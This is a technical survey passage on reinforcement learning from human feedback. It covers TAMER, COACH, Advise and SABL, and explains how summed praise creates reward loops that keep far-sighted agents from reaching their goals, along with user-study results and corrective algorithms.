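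The trainer could try to make reaching the goal more rewarding than looping. At γ = 0.99, this would take a reward above 24.6, or 25 presses in quick succession. Alternatively, the trainer could punish moves to the left more strongly. If each such move gets a reward of −p, looping stops being worthwhile once p reaches γ + γ² − 1, which is 0.71 at γ = 0.9 and 0.97 at γ = 0.99. The trainer of a far-sighted agent therefore has to punish every step back almost as strongly as they reward a step forward. Knox and Stone think this may be "severely unnatural" for people.

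Programmers who add bonuses to a reward by hand had run into such loops before. A technique called potential-based shaping avoids them by making the bonuses cancel out around any loop. A similar fault can arise in learning from preferences.

### When the goal leads back to the start

The trap depends on the run coming to an end. Suppose instead that an agent entering the goal returns to cell 1, and that rewards after that point still count. The task is now continuing, and an agent that always moves right earns +1 at every step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). That is 3.33 at γ = 0.7, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, far more than the loop earns in each case. No other behaviour can do better, since no step earns more than +1. For any γ below 1, a single move to the left lowers the total by 1.5. At γ = 1 both totals are infinite, so the agent can't compare them.

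The same reasoning explains why a surplus of praise does less harm in continuing tasks. If a trainer adds the same amount c to every reward, the return of every policy rises by c/(1 − γ), so their ranking doesn't change. In an episodic task, the policies that take longest to finish gain the most.

Even in a continuing task, uneven praise can lead the agent to avoid the goal. Suppose the trainer gives +3 for moving right from cell 2, perhaps because the agent found that move hard to learn, and nothing for moving right from cells 1 and 3. Moving left still earns −0.5. Going from cell 2 through the goal and back to cell 2 earns 3 in three steps, or 1 per step. Looping between cells 2 and 3 earns 2.5 in two steps, or 1.25 per step, so a far-sighted agent loops. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on how people actually distribute their praise.

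### Discounting in Mountain Car and the episodic grid world

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone first tested the idea on data they already had. Using the human reward models of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, they trained new agents on each fixed model for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal.

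At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. With γ = 1, the agents drove well at first and then quickly got worse. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each one kept driving through roughly the same circuit of states. Although the agents failed at the task with γ = 1, they collected more predicted human reward per episode, which was their learning objective, than they did with γ = 0 for all 19 models.

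These people had trained myopic agents, though, and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked ahead. To test this, Knox and Stone needed a far-sighted agent that could keep up with a live trainer. They built VI-TAMER, which learns the human reward model as TAMER does and plans with it at the same time. The planning part is value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours:

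$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Bigl[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The designer has to supply these probabilities. To choose a move, the agent computes the expression in brackets for each action and takes the action with the highest value.

In the episodic corridor, the agent learns to turn away from the goal within two sweeps of value updates. With γ = 0.9, all values starting at zero, and cells 1, 2 and 3 updated in that order, the first sweep gives each cell a value of 1. In the second, cell 2 rises to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Turning back from cell 3 is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21, more than the 1 for entering the goal.

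The grid world in the experiment had 30 cells, and the shortest path to the goal took 19 moves. The agent moved every 0.8 seconds, and between moves VI-TAMER swept through all the cells about 40 times. These sweeps kept the agent's behaviour close to the best possible for the current reward model, so Knox and Stone could attribute differences in performance to the learning objective.

Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to teach "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water as fast as possible. The trainers were free to decide what to reward. After steering the frog to the water themselves and holding a practice session, each trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone excluded some people, for instance those who gave almost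 no feedback, which left 42 trainers.

Fewer agents reached the goal all five times as γ increased. Compared with γ = 0, the drop was clear at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not at 0.7 (p = 0.44). This is similar to the corridor, where the agent starts to loop at a γ of about 0.82, but the agreement is partly luck because that threshold depends on the sizes of the presses and the layout of the task. The reward models give more direct evidence, as 35 of the 42 had at least one positive circuit. With those 35, an agent that maximised the undiscounted sum would never have gone to the goal.

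The balance of positive and negative reward depended on the agent's discount factor, γ. With γ = 0, every trainer gave more positive than negative reward. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more negative reward. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal were the ones whose trainers gave the most positive reward relative to negative. A trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the reward key had little effect and that only the punishment key worked. Trainers can evidently adapt to some extent, but often not enough, since half of those who gave mainly negative reward still left a positive circuit somewhere in the model.

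### What far-sighted agents learned in a continuing task

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone then changed the grid world so that the agent's calculations treated reaching the goal as a move back to the start. The trainers, this time 107 of them across the five discount factors, still saw the robot reach the water and begin again.

Success rates were now similar for every γ below 1, with the highest at γ = 0.99, and lower for γ = 1. The link between praise and failure also disappeared. With γ at 0.9 or below, more successful agents received a larger share of positive reward. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from a live trainer's reward.

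That alone gives no reason to prefer planning, since myopic agents did about as well. Knox and Stone therefore tested whether agents that had reached the goal five times in under 300 steps could also find it from outside the route they had practised. They started each agent in ten different cells off the shortest path and gave it 100 steps to reach the goal each time. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached it from every cell, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Some of the difference may come from exploration, because the discount factor may have affected how often agents visited these cells during training.

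A harder test blocked the shortest path with an obstacle two cells below the goal. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found a way around it. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, and none did at lower values. Most successful agents had therefore learned only a route, while about half of those at γ = 0.99, the highest usable value, had also learned where the goal was.

### Larger tasks and tasks with a pit

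VI-TAMER can update every state many times between moves because there are only 30. In larger tasks, most algorithms mainly update states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone built a version that does this by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's current cell and updating only the moves along them. With this version, the median time to first reach the goal in the continuing grid world at γ = 0.99 rose from 70 steps to 250.

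Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again responsible. Values start at zero, so praise makes the places an agent has already considered look better than places it has not. In the corridor, suppose that cell 1 has an estimated value of 5 and cell 3 still has its starting value of 0. With γ = 0.99, moving right from cell 2 seems to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, and moving left seems to be worth −0.5 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.45. The agent turns back, so it doesn't learn what cell 3 is worth, and the trainer gets no chance to praise it there. Starting with high values would make the agent explore, but they point out that too much exploration would look to the trainer like a refusal to learn.

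Making the task continuing helped less under these conditions. In the grid world, the locally updating agents did about equally well in both versions. When Knox and Stone reused the 19 Mountain Car models with a goal that led back to the start, performance improved at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. Performance still remained poor above γ = 0.9. Average performance was best at γ = 0.7, but the difference from γ = 0 was small enough to be due to chance.

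In the episodic version, a grid world with only a goal also lets trainers succeed by punishing every action, because the agent will head for the goal to end the punishment. To prevent this, Knox and Stone added a pit in their last experiment, closer to the start than the goal was. An agent that received only punishment would do best to jump into the pit. They had 59 people train either VI-TAMER or the locally updating version, in an episodic or a continuing task, always with γ = 0.99.

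VI-TAMER did best in the continuing task. In the episodic task, the locally updating agent reached the goal ten times more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), even though it was the worse planner. Knox and Stone suspect that the local agent was less likely to find the positive circuits. If they are right, improving only the planner makes the agent behave worse when the learning objective is wrong. Each group had only 14 to 16 trainers, so the comparison needs repeating.

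### Praise as a message

These studies show that adding up feedback goes wrong, but they don't explain why people give feedback that contains such loops. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) suggests that trainers use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct. They expect the learner to act on that information and don't consider that it might collect praise for its own sake.

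To test this, Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were a garden it had to stay out of. A trainer who praises correct moves and scolds incorrect ones creates a positive circuit. The dog can walk up the path, go back down through the garden and step onto the path again at the start. Of the six moves in this circuit, four earn praise and two earn a scolding.

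In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for the circuit added up to +1.20 on average and was positive for 36 of the 39. They did not assume that dogs ignore the future. The later journal version reports that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

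The trainers fell into two main groups of 17. One group praised correct moves and scolded incorrect ones, as the theory predicts. The other praised any move that kept the dog on the path, even one that led away from the house. This creates a worse circuit, because the dog can earn praise by walking back and forth. Ho and colleagues had not expected this second pattern. These trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. Whatever their reason, the pattern is a problem for Ho and colleagues' theory, because a learner that took this praise to mean "correct" would also learn the wrong direction to walk.

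In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script that made it seem to improve, and on the last day it walked the circuit. The trainers had praised the dog less as it improved, but 24 of the 37 still gave positive feedback for the circuit, and the average was +0.67. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended the training for another 41 people so that the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the circuit. The average for the circuit was lower in this group, at 0.19, which was too close to zero to count as positive. Praise for correct steps along the path had faded but not stopped.

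A scripted dog cannot exploit its trainer, so Ho and colleagues next had 180 people train dogs that really learned. Some dogs maximised the sum of the feedback, and others treated it as evidence of what the trainer wanted. The second kind of learner starts with a range of possible target policies π\* and updates their probabilities after each signal:

$$P(\pi^*\mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\,\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

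where fᵢ is the feedback for action aᵢ in state sᵢ. In the corridor, suppose that the agent in cell 2 thinks left and right equally likely to be correct, and assumes that a trainer praises a correct move 90 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 10 per cent of the time. One press of praise for moving right raises the probability that right is correct from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. More praise makes the agent surer, but there is nothing for it to accumulate, so it has no reason to go back for more.

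By the end of the ten simulated days, all kinds of dog mostly stayed on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The dogs that maximised the sum of their feedback went back and forth collecting praise for steps along the path, and their trainers did not respond by praising them less. Dogs that planned ahead received slightly more praise for these steps than dogs that learned by trial and error. Another 180 people trained dogs that never took random actions, with much the same outcome. A third group of 180 trained learners that were drawn as small children, and again had more success when the learner treated feedback as evidence.

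In simulations, Ho and colleagues found that a trainer could teach the task to every type of learner by generously rewarding arrival at the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. Human trainers could have done the same, and a bonus for the dog's final performance gave them a reason to. They watched their own strategy fail and mostly kept to it, which makes this stronger evidence than the scripted experiments. In a related study, *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that makes a point but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that does leave them worse off.

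### When planning is worth the risk

Planning with human feedback helps only if the feedback conveys something about the goal. Knox and Stone contrast two ways of giving feedback. In one, the trainer gives +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which conveys only the goal. In the other, the trainer gives +1 for every move that follows the desired policy and −1 for every other move, which conveys only the policy. Many of their trainers described a strategy like the second. In the corridor, the presses of +1 and −0.5 also convey only a policy. If the goal moved to the left end and a wall took its place on the right, a planning agent with the old model would do no better than a TAMER agent, because it would walk to the wall and keep pushing against it, expecting +1 each time.

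The 9 agents that got around the obstacle show that some trainers convey more than a policy. But these agents were in a small world whose rules they knew in full, and they came from sessions that had already gone well. Knox and Stone recommend that an agent that might have to learn a task with a goal either be myopic or treat the task as continuing. For present applications, where an agent usually can't update every state, they advise myopic learning. They leave far-sighted learning to research because it has a larger potential gain, since an agent that knows the goal could find a better route than any its trainer had in mind.

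## Feedback as a comment on the agent's current behaviour

The more successful dogs in Ho and colleagues' work treated each signal as evidence of what the trainer wanted instead of adding up praise. Two earlier algorithms, policy shaping and SABL, also treat feedback as evidence. Both assume that a trainer's reaction to an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving, but experiments have since shown that it does. A third algorithm, COACH, uses this dependence.

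### Counting praise and blame

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating praise and blame as votes on whether an action is right. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that each signal is correct only with probability C, the *consistency* of the feedback. Let Δ be the number of times the trainer has praised an action in a given state, minus the number of times they have blamed it. If right and wrong start out equally likely, the probability that the action is right is

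$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Suppose C is 0.7 and the corridor trainer has praised moving right from cell 2 four times and scolded it once by mistake. Then Δ is 3 and the probability is 0.93. If C is 0.5, the feedback is pure noise and the formula gives 0.5 no matter how many times the trainer gives feedback.

This formula allows several actions in a state to be right. If only one can be, praise for one action counts against the others, and the probability of action a becomes proportional to

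$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_j}$$

In the corridor, scolding a move to the left is then worth exactly as much as praising a move to the right.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man and Frogger. The agent learned from both the game's score and a teacher's labels, and it multiplied the probabilities from the two sources. A program supplied the labels in place of a human teacher. When the labels were always correct, Advise achieved 77 per cent of the largest possible improvement over a learner without feedback in Pac-Man, and 45 per cent in Frogger. The best of three methods that first turned the labels into numbers achieved 58 and 16 per cent. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as the learner without feedback, while the other three methods did worse.

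Advise was given the true value of C, which nobody knows for a human trainer. When the true value was 0.8 but the algorithm used 0.55, it made almost no use of the feedback. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who judged recorded moves. The agent averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another with their feedback, 444 and 372 with a simulated teacher, and 426 and 354 with no teacher. The simulated teacher used a single winning policy and marked any other move as wrong, whereas people accepted several ways to win.

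The same people gave no feedback on 30 per cent of the moves. Counting their silence as praise improved the agent's learning, even when the researchers had told them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. The improvement may have more to do with the quality of the recorded play than with what people meant by their silence. Cederborg and colleagues also found that praising every recorded move worked better than scolding every one, because the recorded play was better than random.

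### What a silent trainer means

Some dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and ignore mistakes. A learner that knows this can take silence as a sign that it was wrong. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues used this idea to build an algorithm called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL).

SABL models the trainer in two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and makes a mistake with probability ε. They then either respond or stay silent. The probability of silence is μ⁺ if they judged the action correct and μ⁻ if they judged it incorrect. This gives

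$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$
$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose the agent moves right from cell 2 and the trainer says nothing, with ε = 0.05 and left and right equally likely to be correct beforehand. If the trainer mostly rewards (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9), silence has probability 0.14 when right is correct and 0.86 when it is wrong, so the probability that right is correct drops from 0.5 to 0.14. If the trainer mostly punishes (the two μ values swapped), it rises to 0.86. If the trainer responds equally often to correct and incorrect actions, it stays at 0.5.

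The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on who is training. In the journal version, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 training sessions by volunteers, many of them from dog-training forums. The trainer mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones in 125 sessions, responded to both in 93, mainly punished in 6, and rarely responded at all in 3. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk responded to both in most sessions, including 151 of the 178 with a virtual dog.

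The volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase rats that approached from 12 points around a field. SABL, set to expect balanced feedback, learned the correct response to all 12 in 53 per cent of sessions. A TAMER-like algorithm that ignored silence did so in 17 per cent, and a Cobot-like algorithm that counted silence as zero reward did so in 19 per cent. A second version of SABL, I-SABL, estimates μ⁺ and μ⁻ during training. In a second study, with more dog trainers, I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL.

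Assuming the wrong trainer strategy can be worse than ignoring silence. In a simulated grid world with a trainer who mostly rewarded, I-SABL identified the task after about 69 steps. SABL needed about 153 when it assumed balanced feedback and so ignored silence. When it assumed a trainer who mostly punished, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after each mistake as approval. The task was easy for I-SABL to identify, though, because there were only 192 possibilities.

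### One step by three different dogs

In both algorithms, the chance of praise depends on whether the action is right. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether praise also depends on what the agent usually does.

In one experiment, people on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each trainer was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and was shown examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for punishment, and 50, for praise and treats. The dogs followed a script in which each behaved in its usual way for two rounds, then took the alright dog's detour in the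 third.

The first step of that round was therefore the same for every trainer. Trainers whose dog had been bad gave it 9.8 on average, those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The first average differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

In earlier studies such as Cobot's, people gave less feedback as time went on, but they may have just grown tired. Fatigue doesn't explain why one group praised the same step that the others criticised. Zhang and colleagues call models *policy-dependent* if they allow feedback to depend on the agent's current behaviour, and *policy-independent* if they don't, as with TAMER's.

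### Advantage feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback on an agent's current behaviour resembles the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). A trainer who gives *advantage feedback* praises actions that are better than what the agent currently does and criticises those that are worse.

Suppose that a state offers three actions with action values of 0, 1 and 2. The state value is the average of these, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

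| How often the agent takes the worst, middle and best action | State value | Feedback for the worst | Feedback for the middle | Feedback for the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.03 | −0.03 | +0.97 | +1.97 |
| one third each | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 1.97 | −1.97 | −0.97 | +0.03 |

The middle action receives feedback of about +1 while the agent favours the worst action and about −1 once it favours the best, although the action's value never changes. Praise for the best action falls from about 2 to almost nothing as the agent adopts it. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to teach because the trainer can stop rewarding what the agent already does, give the most feedback where it matters most, and always point to the next improvement. Regret is the corresponding idea for preferences between stretches of behaviour, and it compares decisions with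 the best ones available.

The dog experiment only partly supports this account. An alright step by an alright dog is neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage should be about zero. Yet it received an average of −18.3, the harshest of the three, perhaps because the trainers were annoyed that the dog had not responded to two rounds of feedback. The result shows that feedback depends on the agent's behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

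Fading praise misleads a learner that treats feedback as a fixed label for each action. Suppose a TAMER model predicts feedback of 1.5 for the best action and 1 for the middle one. The prediction for the middle action dates from when the agent favoured the worst. The agent now takes the best action regularly, so the trainer's praise for it falls to 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for the best action drops to 0.95, and the agent goes back to the middle action. The trainer then gives −1, which lowers the prediction for the middle action to 0, and the agent returns to the best action. Such lapses continue until negative feedback has corrected every outdated prediction. The 2009 version of TAMER avoids this problem if the trainer goes directly from strong praise to silence, because it doesn't learn from silence.

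Advise ignores the strength of praise, so fading praise does less harm, but it never gives old feedback less weight. If the trainer praised the middle action five times early on and C is 0.7, the probability that the action is right is 0.99, and the trainer must criticize it five times to bring that probability back to 0.5.

### How COACH updates the policy

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, changes the policy directly without storing predictions of feedback. It modifies a standard family of methods in which one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates state values. After each step, the critic compares the result with its estimate:

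$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where s′ is the new state. In the corridor, with γ = 1 and an agent that chooses its moves by coin flip, a move right from cell 2 gives −1 − 6 + 10 = +3, which is exactly its advantage. When the world is partly random, δ equals the advantage on average, provided the state values are correct. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if a person's feedback is already like the advantage, it can replace the critic's output.

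Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s, and ρ for the expected return from the start. A result called the policy gradient theorem shows how to change θ to raise ρ:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇ gives the direction in which a change in θ raises a quantity fastest. The formula makes actions with high values more likely. An agent takes only one action at a time, so it can't add up all of them as the formula requires. But it takes action a with probability π(s, a), and dividing by that probability compensates for frequent actions getting more updates. With f as the trainer's feedback and α as the step size, this gives the COACH update:

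$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

Averaged over the agent's choices, the π in the denominator cancels and leaves the inner sum of the theorem with f in place of Q. The algorithm therefore converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q(s,a) - v(s)$$

where v(s) is any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. It makes no difference on average because the probabilities in a state always add up to 1:

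$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi(s,a)\,v(s) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(s,a) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If v(s) is zero, the trainer is giving action values, and if it is the state value, they are giving advantages. Both work.

Suppose the agent in cell 2 moves right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The fraction in the update is then 1 − p for a move right and −p for a move left. If θ starts at 0, so that p = 0.5, and the step size is 1, a press of +1 for moving right raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A press of −0.5 for moving left instead raises θ to 0.25 and p to 0.56.

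### Five behaviours on a robot

One of the co-authors used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller and could not see the image features that the robot used. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- following a ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
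- hiding from the ball
- going to a cylinder
- travelling back and forth between the ball and the cylinder

For the cylinder task, the trainer used a method from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it feedback of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the last two, and it tended to forget old behaviours as it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case in which it forgot every time. They first taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that TAMER added up into a large label. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward.

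The single press gave a much smaller label than the earlier burst of presses, so it lowered TAMER's prediction for staying still. If the model had predicted 4 for staying and 3 for driving, one press of +1 with a step size of 0.5 would have cut the prediction for staying to 2.5, below the prediction for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

The study shows that COACH can work on a fast robot with a noisy camera, but it is weak evidence that people give advantage feedback, because the only trainer was an expert who deliberately gave less praise over time. TAMER's failure when the ball was used as a lure is also weak evidence about how to interpret a button press, because only COACH could credit the +4 to a long stretch of past behaviour.

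### What the trainer can see

A trainer would have to know the agent's policy to give exact advantage feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in practice people estimate the policy from the agent's actions. A few actions give little information about the policy, since an agent that moves right from a cell 60 per cent of the time still has about a one in five chance of doing so three times in a row. A trainer who sees this may conclude that the agent has learned the move and stop praising it.

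The trainer would also have to foresee how the agent will behave later. For the coin-flipping agent in the corridor, the advantage of moving right is +1 in cell 1, +3 in cell 2 and +5 in cell 3, where a wrong move sends it back to wander. Few people would work this out, and the corridor trainer gives +1 for moving right in every cell. Using the same value does no harm if each cell has its own θ, because the average change in θ then depends only on the difference between the feedback for the two moves in that cell. With fixed feedback, this simple form of COACH comes to favour the same actions as TAMER. If the cells share parameters, as they must in any large task, the size of the feedback in each cell matters too, because an update for one cell also changes the policy in others.

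Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make the agent's behaviour easier to interpret in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their version of COACH, Deep COACH, controlled an agent in the video game Minecraft from screen pixels. Like Deep TAMER, it combined a pre-trained image compressor with a store of past feedback. Two of the authors taught it to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, using fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training per task. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and feedback could not change this.

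The Deep COACH agent always took its most probable action because random choices would have confused the trainer, although Arumugam and colleagues concede that the theory requires random choices. They also kept the probabilities close to even so that a few button presses could change the agent's behaviour. As a result, an agent that only slightly preferred an action looked as if it had settled on it.

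### When the trainer praises everything

Suppose the corridor trainer presses +1 after every move. The first move becomes more likely, but the average change to θ is zero. In cell 2, with θ at 0, a praised move right changes θ by +0.5 and a praised move left by −0.5, and each happens half the time. The average change is also zero at any other value of θ, because v(s) can be any constant. For the same reason, a trainer who praises too generously will still teach the right policy on average if good moves get more praise. The trainer's actual presses of +1 and −0.5 have the same average effect as +0.75 and −0.75.

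This only holds on average, and a chance run of moves to the left can create a habit that takes a long time to disappear. It also depends on the form of the update. On the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that adds the feedback directly to a score for the chosen action, because it worked faster. Under uniform praise, an agent that goes left 60 per cent of the time would then add an average of 0.6 per step to the score for left and only 0.4 to the score for right, which would strengthen its habit of going left. Deep COACH's rule of always taking the most probable action has a similar effect, because the trainer's praise then only goes to the action the agent already prefers.

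### Eligibility traces and three kinds of feedback

The version of COACH that ran on the robot also had an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that lets one press affect all of them. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the record by a factor λ, then adds the latest action. For presses of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action from two thirds of a second earlier kept about a third of its weight. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier kept 83 per cent.

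An eligibility trace helps with credit assignment, but it also gives an action credit for feedback on later actions, so COACH begins to add up feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed this effect in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* and found that the original COACH ignores the discount factor when it learns from rewards. In their example, one route earns 10 at once and another earns 4 and then 10. With γ = 0.5, the first route is better because it is worth 10 and the second is worth 9, but COACH compares 10 with 14 and learns the second.

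Their corrected version, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), doesn't shrink the trace and instead multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. Over an episode, the total change in θ is then proportional to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi(s_t,a_t)}\,\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k f_{t+k}$$

where f with subscript t + k is the feedback on the action taken k steps later. Each action thus gets credit for the discounted sum of all feedback from that point on. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under three kinds of feedback.

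With *reward feedback*, the trainer gives the true reward for each step, so the inner sum estimates the action value and E-COACH is an ordinary policy gradient method. It may still stop at a policy that is only locally best. Shah and colleagues note that people rarely give such feedback.

With *policy feedback*, the trainer gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other. The proof relies on an agent that always acts correctly earning 1 + γ + γ² + …, the most possible. This sum assumes that the task never ends, so the proof doesn't cover a task that stops at the goal. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, entering the goal from cell 3 earns 1, while stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever earns γ/(1 − γ²), or 4.74. A positive circuit can therefore still occur even if the trainer never praises a wrong move.

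With *advantage feedback*, the trace does no harm. Advantages average to zero over the agent's own choices in any state, so the expected feedback on later actions is zero and only the feedback on the action itself remains. This is true whether or not the task ends, but it requires accurate advantages. If the trainer adds +1 to each advantage, the extra praise no longer cancels in the episodic corridor, because the agent receives more of it in longer runs. Generous praise is guaranteed to be harmless when COACH has no trace or the task never ends.

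Shah and colleagues also tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a ten-by-ten grid world, with a program supplying policy, reward or advantage feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three. TAMER did well with policy feedback and badly with reward feedback. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, which it had handled in simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues.

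## Adding human feedback to a reward that already exists

TAMER and COACH agents learn only from the trainer. For many tasks, however, a programmer can write a reward that is correct but uninformative, such as a checkers reward that is usually zero until the game ends. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) looked for ways to use human feedback to speed up learning from such a *coded reward*. In Mountain Car, agents that learned from the coded reward had eventually caught up with TAMER agents. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and coded reward as poor in information but flawless. Coded reward is flawless only by definition, because an MDP's reward function determines which policies are optimal.

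In the corridor, the agent now receives the coded reward of −1 per move as well as the trainer's presses of +1 and −0.5.

### Where the feedback can enter

Training a TAMER agent produces a model of human reward, Ĥ. A second agent that learns action values Q from the coded reward can use Ĥ in several ways. The weight β sets how strongly Ĥ influences this agent.

| Where the feedback enters | Formula | What the learned values measure |
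|---|---|---|
| The reward | R + βĤ replaces R | The return from the mixed reward, so they are biased while β is above 0 |
| The starting values | Q starts at βĤ | The coded return, once experience has replaced the starting values |
| The current values | Q + βĤ replaces Q everywhere | The sum comes to measure the coded return, but Q alone is off by βĤ |
| The choice of action | Take the action with the highest Q + βĤ, but update Q as usual | The coded return of what the agent actually does |
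| Control of the agent | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ | The coded return of what the agent actually does |

If the feedback is added to the reward, the agent learns the values of a different task. With β and γ both at 1, a move right in the corridor earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a move left earns −1.5. The agent learns that moving right from cell 2 is worth 0, although its value under the coded reward is −2. This bias is harmless as long as the agent still learns a higher value for moving right than for moving left.

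The entries for starting and current values assume values stored in a table, a fixed β and enough visits to every action. Under these conditions the two methods are closely related, because Q + βĤ changes as an ordinary estimate that started at βĤ would.

The last two methods, which Knox and Stone call *action biasing* and *control sharing*, learn values from coded reward alone, without praise. With Sarsa(λ), the algorithm Knox and Stone used, those values still depend on how the agent behaves, including any behaviour the trainer has caused. A person can also take the controls directly, which gives the agent a correction instead of approval.

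Action biasing makes a trainer's mistake easy to undo. In the corridor, moving right from cell 2 has an optimal value 2 higher than moving left. If the trainer wrongly praises moving left, and the model predicts +1 for it and 0 for moving right, the praise can override these values only while β is above 2. If β starts at 10 and shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, it falls below 2 after 80 episodes.

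### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

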